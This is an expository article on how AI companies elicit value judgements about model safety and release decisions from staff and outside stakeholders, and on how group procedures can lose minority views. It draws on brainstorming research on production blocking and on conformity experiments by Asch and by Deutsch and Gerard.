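# How groups of AI developers and stakeholders are asked for value judgements about safety, and whether minority views survive

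## What is being asked, of whom, and by which procedures

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems ask their own staff, outside specialists, users and sometimes ordinary citizens how those systems should behave, which risks are worth taking and whether to release a finished model to the public. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their judgements in a form others can use. It may be an hour's meeting, an online questionnaire or a panel that sits for several weekends. The procedures differ in who takes part, who hears whom and how they combine opinions into one result. Those differences affect what happens to a minority view, meaning a judgement that few members of the group hold. The people who hold it need not belong to a social minority, and a view that is rare inside a company may be common outside it.

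### Why a model needs value judgements

When a user asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is dangerous, a refusal protects a person who is thinking of self-harm but fails a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. Medical facts help, but somebody still has to decide whether protecting the first person matters more than helping the second when the chatbot cannot tell them apart. That decision is a value judgement, which is a judgement about what is good, acceptable or more important.

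Hundreds of guidelines for AI exist, but many describe values so generally that developers must interpret them case by case, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025). Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the public documentation of six families of language models from five organisations. All the developers aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they rarely stated which should take priority in a conflict. When they did, the priorities varied. In an early OpenAI project, researchers told paid raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response.

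Chalkidis concluded that the development team, acting for its employer, most likely chose the objectives, though in half of the cases the documentation contained no statement about who chose them. An audit of documents cannot detect a consultation that nobody wrote up, and some companies have since published more. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and includes heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values.

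A broader consultation would not find a single public opinion either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a dataset of people's preferences about AI, found open controversy over guardrails, the limits on what a system will do. Nearly everyone wanted truthfulness, but they disagreed about what makes a statement true.

### Estimates and value judgements

"There is a 1% chance of serious failure" is an estimate, a claim about what is or will be the case. "1% is too high" is a value judgement. Test results and incident records can show that the estimate is wrong, but they cannot by themselves show that 1% is too high. Facts are still relevant to that judgement, such as who would benefit from the system.

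Risk managers in older industries separate estimating a risk from deciding how much risk to accept. In the standard process that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes, an organisation estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, then compares the result with a limit it set beforehand. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Whoever sets such limits must make judgements that data cannot settle about how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. The paper argues that AI companies already make these decisions implicitly by developing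 and releasing models.

Explicit limits on acceptable risk are still uncommon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers of the most advanced systems mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. These thresholds stand in for risk and don't specify how much harm, at what probability, a company would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the assessment also called for the maximum risk the company would accept in each domain, preferably as a probability and a severity.

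An invented case shows how the two kinds of judgement become mixed. A company has tested a new model and added safeguards. It asks eight of its staff and four outsiders whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Ten think it is, but a staff engineer and an outside physician privately disagree.

Each of the twelve has an estimate of the chance of serious failure, *p*, and a maximum chance they would tolerate given the model's benefits, *t*. A person answers "acceptable" when *p* ≤ *t*. Suppose the engineer puts *p* at 3% and *t* at 2%, while the physician puts *p* at 1% and *t* at 0.1%. Both answer no. A convincing new test that brought everyone's estimate down to 1% would change the engineer's answer but not the physician's. One of the ten may put the chance of failure at 5% and tolerate 10%. That person thinks failure is more likely than either dissenter does, but still counts towards the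 majority. A show of hands records only the ten-to-two split, so the company cannot tell whether it needs better tests or a debate about how much risk to tolerate. It could find out by asking each person for *p* and *t* separately.

The separation is never perfect, because value judgements also enter into the estimate. Somebody has to decide what counts as a serious failure and what to compare the risk against. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that measure added risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model only has to be little worse than the last, total risk can rise a long way without any single release looking unacceptable. Financial incentives can also distort the estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a binding limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

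### Developers and stakeholders

From here on, "developers" means people in any role at a company or laboratory that builds AI systems, and "stakeholders" means people outside it who are affected by its systems or have relevant knowledge. The eight and the four in the example are in different positions, even though they may be equally intelligent and well-meaning.

Many developers own part of the company whose product they are judging. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that Anthropic had around 5,300 employees when it went public in November 2026, and that staff options and other share awards were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the issue price. Cameron also quotes an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each. A vote to delay a release may therefore cost the voter money. These holdings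 create a financial motive to oppose delay, but a disaster would hurt shareholders too, and the size of a holding does not show how its owner judges risk.

Rank matters for the engineer in a way it does not for the outside physician. The engineer's manager may be one of the other seven staff members and may have promised the launch date. The physician has no promotion to lose, though she may want the company to invite her again. The engineer has seen the test logs, but confidentiality may rule out discussing them with friends or colleagues elsewhere. The physician sees only the summary the company prepares, so she may lack the information that would support her doubt.

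The people who would be harmed by a failure are mostly not consulted, and it can be hard even to list them. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard that, for self-driving cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside drivers. There is no comparably obvious list for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues also found that methods for involving affected people systematically remain limited or little used, even though many frameworks urge companies to involve them.

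Members of both groups disagree among themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates about the two companies' strongest unreleased models. Some insiders thought the problem of controlling such models could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Anonymous sources can show that employees disagree but not how many hold each view, so we cannot tell from them whether either is a minority view. Some people also fall between the two groups. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

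### The main procedures

In a *workshop*, people meet in person or online to work through a question with a facilitator. They may sort cards, discuss cases in small groups or draft rules, and the output is often a set of notes that the organisers interpret afterwards. Some organisers first collect material from each participant. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) sets out a design in which users of AI systems keep a diary of occasions when a system acted against their values, then meet in small groups to negotiate which values were at stake.

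A *survey* puts the same questions to many people separately. Respondents do not hear one another, so they cannot talk each other out of an opinion or offer each other new reasons. The wording of the questionnaire limits what they can express. If it has no box for "acceptable, but only for hospitals", that judgement goes unrecorded.

The *nominal group technique* is a meeting with strict stages. Members first write down their ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, while a facilitator lists every idea where all can see it. The group discusses the ideas to clarify them, and then each member privately votes on or ranks them. The silent stage exists because people in open conversation lose ideas while they wait for a turn (production blocking) or hold them back for fear of how others will judge them (evaluation apprehension).

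In the *Delphi method*, members do not have to meet. An organiser sends out a questionnaire, collects anonymous answers with reasons, and sends everyone a summary of both. Members may then change their answers in the next round. The physician would learn that most of the group tolerates a 1% risk and why, and the others would read her reasons without knowing whose they were. Organisers stop after a set number of rounds or when the answers no longer change much. They may want agreement, or only a clear account of where members disagree.

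A *deliberative panel* takes longer than any of these. The organisers select a group, often by lottery so that it resembles a wider population, and give it balanced information. The members question experts, hold a moderated discussion and then deliver a judgement. The panel is meant to show what people would think after learning about the subject and hearing each other, whereas a survey records what they think now.

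Organisers also combine these forms, for instance by sending a survey before a workshop and another one after it.

### Four points at which a minority view can disappear

The company in the example wants to know what its twelve advisers think. It can lose the two dissenting judgements at four points before it reaches an answer.

*Nobody invites the people who hold the view.* Suppose one in six people in the relevant population would call the risk unacceptable. A random draw of twelve people would include nobody with that view about 11% of the time, since (5/6)¹² ≈ 0.11. For the four outsiders alone, the figure is 48%. A manager who picks colleagues known to be constructive can unintentionally make this exclusion more likely than a random draw would.

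People who hold a minority view may attend a meeting but not voice it. An engineer may fear for his standing, or think he is the only one with doubts. If he and a physician would each speak up only after hearing another person express doubt, both stay silent and the minutes record a unanimous view.

*Someone voices a minority view, and the group disregards it.* The physician objects, someone replies that the safety team has looked into it, and the conversation returns to the launch plan. Or the group treats her value judgement as a factual mistake and explains the test results to her again.

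*The result leaves out the minority view.* Aggregation is the rule for combining many individual judgements into one result, and some rules preserve minority views that others hide. Suppose the twelve panel members rate the release from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fully acceptable). If ten give it a 4 and the two dissenters give it a 1, the mean is 3.5. The mean is also 3.5 if six give it a 4 and six give it a 3, although nobody in that group objects strongly. The median in the first case is 4, the same as if all twelve had given it a 4. A written summary can also hide the objections by saying that "the panel was broadly comfortable".

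A procedure that keeps minority views from being lost at one stage may not protect them at the next. Anonymous questionnaires may encourage an engineer to express a doubt, but the doubt will not be visible in the results if the organiser reports only a median.

### Outvoting a view and suppressing it

A minority is not entitled to have its view adopted. If ten people have understood the objection, weighed it and still find the risk acceptable, the company may reasonably follow them. A procedure that let any two members block a decision would let a different minority determine the result each time. Whether a minority view survives depends on how it was rejected, including whether the majority understood and weighed it first.

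The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, avoids formal votes, so it has thought for decades about how to treat minority views. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes its rule of "rough consensus", under which a group may go ahead over an objection once it has honestly considered the objection and judged that other matters outweigh it. The group must give the objector an explanation, and the objector can appeal. A large majority cannot meet this standard by simply declaring the objection invalid, and Resnick thinks that counting heads can let important minority views get lost. He also separates agreement from capitulation. If a member still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed but tells the others to do what they want because he is tired of arguing, the chair should not count him as agreeing.

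The rule applies only partly to AI safety. Resnick writes about engineering, where an objection is usually either a technical fault that someone can examine or a matter of taste that its holder can live with. The physician's objection that a 1% risk to other people's lives is too high is neither, and no one can answer it by running the code. The group can still show that it understood her point, give its reasons for a higher limit, and record the split with her reasons in terms she would accept as her own. Doing so doesn't stop the model's release, but executives reading the report learn that two of the twelve advisers found the risk unacceptable, and why. If the engineer never spoke and the physician gave up, the model would still be released, and executives would read that the advisers agreed.

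### What the evidence can show

Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers assign people to procedures at random and can attribute differences in the results to the procedure. Most come from social psychology and political science, and the typical participant is a student or paid volunteer working on an invented problem, with no stake in the outcome and no manager present. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect in an AI company than to its size. Many also use tasks with a correct answer, which a pure value judgement lacks.

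Surveys and interviews of developers reach the people in question more directly, but they record only what respondents are willing to report, and those with most to fear may not reply. An observer at a workshop can document who spoke and whose words reached the final notes, but will find silence harder to interpret. Field trials of deliberative panels put real public questions to ordinary citizens, but often lack a comparison group that used another method. Trials of software that combines opinions can measure whether participants, including those who began in the minority, endorse the combined text. Companies' own reports are sometimes the only source on how a firm consulted people and what it changed afterwards, but the firm decides what to include.

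## Experiments on why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Before the twelve advisers in the example can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, somebody has to raise the relevant considerations, such as which failures count as serious, who would suffer them, and whether releasing the system only to hospitals would be safer than a general release. Companies usually gather these points by having people talk in a group. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared groups that talk with people who work alone, mostly by counting the ideas each produces. They found that a talking group can lose many of its members' ideas even when nobody is hostile or has a career to protect, largely because people have to wait their turn to speak.

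### Interacting and nominal groups

The research began as a test of brainstorming, which the advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised in the 1950s. Group members try to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and withhold criticism. Osborn claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim in 1958, using a design that later researchers copied. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes the design. Some participants brainstormed together for 12 minutes in groups of four, called interacting groups. Others worked alone for the same time. Four people will nearly always think of more ideas than one person, so a fair test of Osborn's claim compares four people talking with four people working alone. The researchers pooled the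 ideas of four people who had worked alone, counted duplicates once, and treated the total as the score of a "nominal group". (In the nominal group technique, despite its name, people do meet.) The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the interacting groups.

Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 such experiments in 1987. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference had all used pairs. The results for quality depended on the measure. Nominal groups always scored higher when researchers added up the quality ratings of all the ideas, but that total rises with the number of ideas. The average quality of an idea showed no consistent pattern.

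The loss also occurs outside student groups. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, gave problems to 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. Each person worked on some problems alone and others in a group of four, and the nominal groups again did better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Brainstorming Electronically* reports that dozens of studies of groups of four or more, with managers among the participants, all found the same result.

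### Free riding

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations in four experiments at Tübingen in West Germany. One was free riding: group members may make less effort because nobody will measure their individual contributions, or because the others will probably supply whatever is needed. If free riding explained the gap, the gap should close once people in both settings expected the same kind of assessment.

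In Experiment 1, 48 schoolboys aged 15 to 17 had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half of them talked in groups of four and half worked alone. The experimenters told some boys in each half that they would compare each person's output with someone else's, and told the rest that they would look only at the combined output of four people. Expecting a personal assessment raised the average from about 24 ideas to 32 for the groups that talked, and from about 65 to 84 for nominal groups, which pooled the ideas of four boys who had worked alone.

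So free riding probably did reduce output, but nominal groups produced more than two and a half times as many ideas as interacting groups under either instruction. Whether the boys worked alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in scores, and the type of assessment for about 8%. Each average comes from only three groups, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but the gap was far too large to be due to chance.

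### Evaluation apprehension

Osborn banned criticism to prevent evaluation apprehension, the fear of how others will judge an idea. The ban may not work, because listeners can still silently think an idea foolish. The boys who had talked in groups did report suppressing more ideas than those who had worked alone.

Experiment 2 measured how this fear affects people working alone. Thirty-six male psychology students each spoke their ideas into a microphone, spending 15 minutes on each of two topics. A third had no audience, a third believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas, and the rest believed that a video of their session would be shown as a demonstration in psychology classes. Students who expected either kind of audience averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for those who expected none.

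Half of the students had controversial topics that went against their peers' opinions, such as how to reduce the number of guest workers. The others had less controversial ones, such as how to improve television entertainment. An audience inhibited students on both kinds of topic, with no sign of a difference, although Diehl and Stroebe had predicted that it would do so only on the controversial ones.

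The number of ideas fell by nearly half, but the experiment involved no groups, so it could not show whether the same fear explains why groups produce less. Experiment 3 tested this with sixty-four psychology students, who worked either in groups of four or alone, with or without the mirror and camera, and with personal or collective assessment. The experimenters reasoned that if members of a group already fear one another's judgement, an outside audience can add little to their fear, so it should reduce a group's output less than that of people working alone. Statisticians call such a difference between two effects an interaction.

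The predicted interaction was not significant. The audience lowered output only among students who expected personal assessment, from 102 ideas to 66 in nominal groups and from 52.5 to 40 in interacting groups. The larger drop in nominal groups fits the hypothesis, but each average comes from just two groups, and an experiment that small was unlikely to detect any but a very large interaction. Diehl and Stroebe acknowledge that the sample may have been too small. They add that the prediction would also fail if group members were already nervous but an outside audience could still make them more so. The missing interaction is therefore weak evidence against evaluation apprehension, and the case for production blocking depends much more on the last experiment.

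### Production blocking

People in a conversation have to wait for their turn, so Diehl and Stroebe tested production blocking in Experiment 4 by imposing the wait on people who were sitting alone. Sixty psychology students, in sets of four, had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some talked together and some worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms, each with a display of four lights. When a student spoke, a sensor switched on that student's light in all four rooms, and the light went off after 1.5 seconds of silence. Some of these students had to wait until every light was off before they spoke, and some could hear the others through earphones.

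| Setting | Had to wait for a turn | Could hear the others | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking together | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms with lights | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms with lights | No | No | 102.7 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106.0 |

Students who could speak whenever they liked produced about twice as many ideas as those who had to wait. This contrast accounted for 96% of the variation between the five conditions, and the remaining differences were not significant. The most informative condition is the one in which students had to wait but could not hear each other, because no colleague could judge their ideas and no conversation could distract them. They still produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who had the same lights but could ignore them. All sixty students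 expected to be assessed individually, so differences in expected assessment cannot explain the gap.

Diehl and Stroebe concluded that blocking causes most of the loss. They did not rule out a contribution from free riding or fear, since they had never varied all three in one experiment. The comparison also has a small flaw, because the waiting rule was not the only difference. The experimenters told the students who had to wait that they were in a group, and told those who could ignore the lights that they were working as individuals.

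Osten (1992) tested both explanations on a larger sample in a master's thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming*. Osten put 171 students into groups of three and varied how much members blocked each other and whether outsiders would evaluate them. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, but outside evaluation did not significantly reduce output.

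### How waiting interrupts thinking

Waiting to speak must itself interfere with producing ideas, because a lack of speaking time explains the evidence poorly. In Experiment 4, the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session. According to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, Diehl and Stroebe later gave talking groups extra time to make up for the waiting, but the groups still produced fewer ideas than people working alone.

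Diehl and Stroebe had suggested that people in a group relax and let others talk, whereas someone alone feels obliged to fill the silence. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx developed a different account, based on memory. *How the group affects the mind* (2006) sets out their model, in which a person looking for ideas repeats a two-stage search, first activating some relevant knowledge and then using it to form an idea. For example, someone thinking about a medical chatbot might recall how night shifts work in a hospital, and then think of testing the chatbot with tired nurses. Another idea about night shifts may follow while that knowledge is still active, but someone who has to hold on to the first idea and listen for a gap in the conversation may never get to the second.

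*Production blocking and idea generation* (Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, 2003) tested the account by imposing delays on individuals working at computer terminals. Long delays disrupted how people organised their ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* connects these results to the two stages, with unpredictable waits interfering with activating knowledge and long waits interfering with turning it into ideas. The experimenters simulated the wait for a turn to speak, so these effects did not depend on being intimidated by a colleague.

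Bouchard (1972) had some groups speak in a fixed order, with members saying "pass" when they had nothing to add, and these groups produced more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe thought the rule had discouraged free riding, because everyone could see who contributed. On the memory account, the fixed order may also have helped simply by making the wait predictable.

### The dispute over fear and waiting

By contrast, Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) thought that social causes, including the fear of evaluation, best explained the pattern of losses across 20 studies, and they regarded blocking as secondary. In their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), which Byron (2012) summarises in *Creative reflections on brainstorming*, interacting groups lost the most ideas when they were large, when an experimenter or another authoritative observer was present, and when members spoke their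 ideas instead of writing them down.

Two of these three findings fit either explanation. In a larger group, people wait longer to speak, but there are also more people who might disapprove. Writing removes the wait and some of the exposure. The effect of an observer is harder to attribute to blocking, because a person who only watches does not make anybody wait longer. However, the studies in a meta-analysis differ from one another in many ways at once, whereas Diehl and Stroebe randomly assigned people to wait or not to wait. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that waiting reduces the number of ideas, but the meta-analysis is still a good reason to doubt that waiting is the only cause.

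The two causes can also work together. Byron points out that someone waiting to speak has time to reconsider an idea, grow nervous about it and drop it. Later reviewers mostly favoured blocking as the explanation. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, call it the most important cause, but also report some evidence that people in groups, especially shy people, hold ideas back for fear of a bad reception.

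### Typing instead of talking

If talking groups lose ideas mainly because members have to wait their turn, most of the loss should disappear when everyone can contribute at once. In electronic brainstorming, members type at the same time and read each other's ideas on a screen. In brainwriting, they do the same with slips of paper. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that the loss disappears with both methods. Reading other people's ideas can even prompt ideas that nobody would have had alone. Talking groups presumably get this benefit too, but the effect of waiting outweighs it.

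A nominal group, whose members work apart, is a harder test for the software than a talking group. Some researchers called the software's gains an illusion, as in *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*. *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, a reply from 1999, concedes that small groups would do no worse, and possibly better, if their members worked apart. It maintains that for large groups electronic brainstorming beats both nominal and talking groups, and cites experiments that Gallupe and colleagues published in 1992. Size could plausibly make this difference, because members of a large group have more of other people's ideas to read and still never have to wait their turn. Most groups in this research had four members, so a panel of twelve would be large by its standards. For a panel of four, a shared document would probably gather about as many points as separate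 emails.

### Twelve people and sixty minutes

Suppose the company gives its twelve advisers 60 minutes to say what worries them about the release. If they share the time equally, each speaks for five minutes and listens for 55. If talk fills only 73% of the hour, as it did in Experiment 4, each speaks for about three minutes and 40 seconds. Meetings seldom divide the time equally. Even if people talk for the full hour, when the manager and two talkative colleagues take 36 minutes between them, the other nine have an average of two minutes and 40 seconds each.

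Now suppose that everybody writes in silence for the first ten minutes. The panel has then spent 120 person-minutes producing points and still has 50 minutes for discussion, or a little over four minutes per person. Diehl and Stroebe similarly recommended that people first develop ideas alone and that a group then discuss and evaluate them.

In the version without writing, the physician thinks of an objection in the eighth minute, which is that the patients who would bear the 1% risk have not agreed to it. Two engineers are arguing about a test result, and by the time they finish, somebody has moved on to the launch plan. She isn't afraid of anyone, but she would have to return the meeting to an earlier topic, so she doesn't raise the objection.

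Blocking can silence any idea, but a group is most likely to lose the ideas that few of its members have. Suppose each person who has a given point voices it with probability *q*, independently of the others. If *k* people have the point, the group misses it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. When *q* is 50%, the group misses a point that ten people share about 0.1% of the time, a point that two people share 25% of the time, and a point that only one person has 50% of the time. If writing first raises *q* to 90%, the last two figures fall to 1% and 10%. These values of *q* are invented, but for any *q* between zero and one, the group is more likely to miss the rarer point. Likewise, the experimenters counted each idea only once, so a member forgetting an idea did not lower the group's score if someone else mentioned it.

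The Psychologist reports a suggestion by researchers that working in a group gives people a sense of continuous activity, so they feel productive while others contribute. Advisers may well therefore leave a meeting satisfied, and asking them on a feedback form whether it covered everything is a poor way to check.

### From student experiments to a release decision

Waiting to speak should also reduce the number of ideas raised in meetings at an AI company, though the size of the effect may differ. People in company meetings also speak one at a time, and the scientists and advertising staff at the Minnesota firm lost ideas as students did. Waiting interferes more with collecting reasons and options than with voting, because everyone can raise their hands at once. Someone waiting to speak may never mention a reason that might have changed how the others voted, or an option that nobody else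 had thought of, such as releasing the model only to hospitals.

A group can list a point and still drop it when deciding which points matter. Rietzschel and Nijstad describe experiments in which groups chose the best of their own ideas. In several of them, the chosen ideas were no better than the average idea on the list. Groups tended to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. Working alone beforehand may help a little. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) recounts an experiment by Putman and Paulus in which people produced ideas either alone or in threes, then chose five as a group. Those who had started alone chose more original ideas, though a similar study by Faure had different results. A group that prefers whatever is easiest to carry out may also be inclined to set aside a moral objection to a release, although such an objection is not the same as an original idea.

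Fear may still play a large part in a company, because these experiments only compared fear with waiting as explanations of the gap between people who talk and people who work alone. If fear affects both, it can be strong and still contribute little to that gap. In Experiment 2, an imagined audience reduced the number of ideas from students working alone by nearly half. The percentages also depend on how frightening the experimenters made the situation, and Diehl and Stroebe say they cannot be sure that their methods matched the strength of these pressures in real groups.

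Some of the topics were sensitive. Diehl and Stroebe note that students regarded many possible answers to the guest-worker question as right-wing and unmentionable. But a student who gave such an answer risked only some awkwardness with classmates, whereas the engineer in the example risks his standing with a manager who has promised a launch date and has not been told to withhold criticism.

A 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson comes a little closer to the engineer's position. They told some participants that everyone else in their group had experience of brainstorming, told others that one unidentified member had, and told the rest nothing about experience. People who believed that all the others were experienced produced the fewest ideas, and those told nothing produced the most. Participants who believed there were experts in their group also reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl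 and Stroebe suggest that these people may have been free riding, since a novice can assume that the experts will supply the good ideas. Both explanations would apply to the engineer, who may be afraid to contradict the safety team or may assume it has already thought of his objection.

Free riding might matter more in a company for another reason. Diehl and Stroebe explain its small effect in their experiments with the economic argument that people leave a task to others when contributing has a downside for them. Suggesting ideas about unemployment had almost no downside for the students. Objecting to a release can have serious downsides for an employee, so by the same argument we should expect more free riding in a release meeting than in the laboratory.

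Silent writing removes the wait to speak but leaves these other pressures largely in place. If the engineer's manager will read his note and recognise the handwriting, he has much the same reason to leave out his doubt as he would in conversation. Experiment 3 suggests that assessing only the group's pooled result may help. Among students working alone, the audience cut the pooled total by about a third when they expected personal assessment, and from 82 to 78 when they expected the experimenters to look only at the pooled result.

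## Experiments on dissent in group discussion

The physician may put her objection on paper during silent writing, but when the panel discusses it, she will learn that nearly everyone else is comfortable with the release. Psychologists have studied how people respond in this situation since the 1950s. Many people who are alone in holding a view give it up, at least aloud. Groups also tend to overlook information that only one member has, and members who already agree push each other toward more extreme views. A persistent minority can change how the others think, although it seldom persuades them immediately.

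### A minority of one

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known of these experiments. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student sat next to last, so he heard almost all of their answers before he spoke. People who judged the lines on their own made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

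The 123 students repeated the majority's mistake in 36.8% of their answers on those 12 rounds. About a quarter never did so, while some did so nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that psychologists usually present the experiment as proof of conformity, although about two thirds of the answers were independent. The objection is fair, but a company that lost one in three dissenting judgements would still badly misjudge its panel's views.

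Participants made errors 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but 15 opponents had no more effect than three. Splitting the twelve advisers into tables of four would therefore do little to reduce the pressure on a physician seated with three supporters of the release.

An ally made much more difference. When one other person gave correct answers, students followed the majority only a quarter as often. Errors also fell, to 9%, when an accomplice chose a line that was even further off than the majority's. Asch's results suggest that the engineer and the physician could each make it easier for the other to speak, even though they object for different reasons.

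Asch also tested what happens when the ally changes sides. In the first six rounds, when they had an ally, 18 of 27 students were completely independent. When the ally then joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as people who had never had support. Errors rose less if the ally instead left the room for an appointment. In the example, the engineer could sincerely change their mind after a convincing new test, leaving the physician alone against eleven.

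Asch's rates illustrate how much it matters whether two dissenters on a panel know about each other. Suppose the advisers speak in turn, and a dissenter goes along with the majority 37% of the time without an ally and 9% of the time with one. If the two dissenters do not know about each other, the first to speak has no ally, and the second has one only if the first objects. The panel then hears both objections 57% of the time and neither 14% of the time. If they have discussed their views beforehand, and knowing of an ally helps as much as hearing one, the panel hears both 83% of the time and neither less than 1% of the time. These exact figures are unlikely to hold in a company, but one dissenter's silence makes the other's more likely.

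Private answers helped too. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 14 students wrote down their answers while the majority still spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%, and no one followed the majority's most extreme mistakes. Asch thought the difference obvious but had too few students to establish it statistically. All but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so the answers weren't fully private. A ballot that the physician hands to the organiser after an hour of hearing others support the launch has the same weakness.

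The basic result has replicated well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25%. In Franzen and Mader's own experiment at the University of Bern, with five accomplices per group, the error rate was 33%. It was 25% when they paid students one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

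Franzen and Mader then asked the 202 students in their analysis five political questions, which have no correct answer. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students said so too, compared with 29% who said so when the accomplices said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. No students answered alone, so we cannot tell how many gave up a view of their own and how many had no firm view. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that the questions were moderate and that the students may rarely have thought about them. People with long experience of a subject, such as a physician who has treated patients for twenty years, may be harder to sway.

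### Informational and normative influence

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named two pressures that can make people give in to a majority. Informational influence leads them to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads them to conform to what others expect, often to avoid disapproval, and it includes the fear of being judged that stops people from sharing some ideas in brainstorming sessions.

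Asch's interviews contain examples of both. Some students quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others suspected that the majority had been misled by an optical illusion, but gave the same answer anyway. A few thought that disagreeing revealed some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with 101 students and varied the amount of normative influence. Some students sat with three accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. The fake majority gave the wrong answer in 24 rounds.

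| Situation | Average number of errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Face to face, after writing down one's own answer | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing down one's own answer | 1.4 |

The prize was a pair of theatre tickets for every member of the five groups with the fewest errors. Following a mistaken majority could only hurt a group's chances of winning, yet the prize doubled the number of errors. Seven of the 15 students who could win it mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and none of those who weren't offered a prize did. The engineer is more like the students who could win the prize than the physician is, because he and his colleagues have a launch date and a share price in common.

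Anonymity alone reduced errors only slightly. Deutsch and Gerard blamed their procedure, since many students had not realised that nobody could identify them. Anonymity also does not remove informational influence, because an anonymous student can still think that three others are probably right. Writing an answer down first reduced errors much more, whether students signed the sheet and handed it in or left it unsigned and later threw it away. A company could therefore ask the twelve advisers to write down their own judgements before anyone speaks.

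Informational influence can be reasonable. If the safety team has run 500 tests and the engineer has seen ten, he should give the team's estimate considerable weight. But the team has no similar advantage in deciding how many deaths would be too many.

In *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, Kaplan and Miller (1987) had some groups discuss a question with a correct answer and others decide what was morally right or appropriate. Each group had to decide either unanimously or by majority. Kaplan and Miller then analysed what members said, separating facts and arguments (informational influence) from appeals to other people's preferences and to norms (normative influence). Questions with a correct answer produced more informational than normative influence, while value questions produced more normative influence. The pattern was stronger when groups had to be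 unanimous, and opinions shifted most when a group had to decide a value question unanimously.

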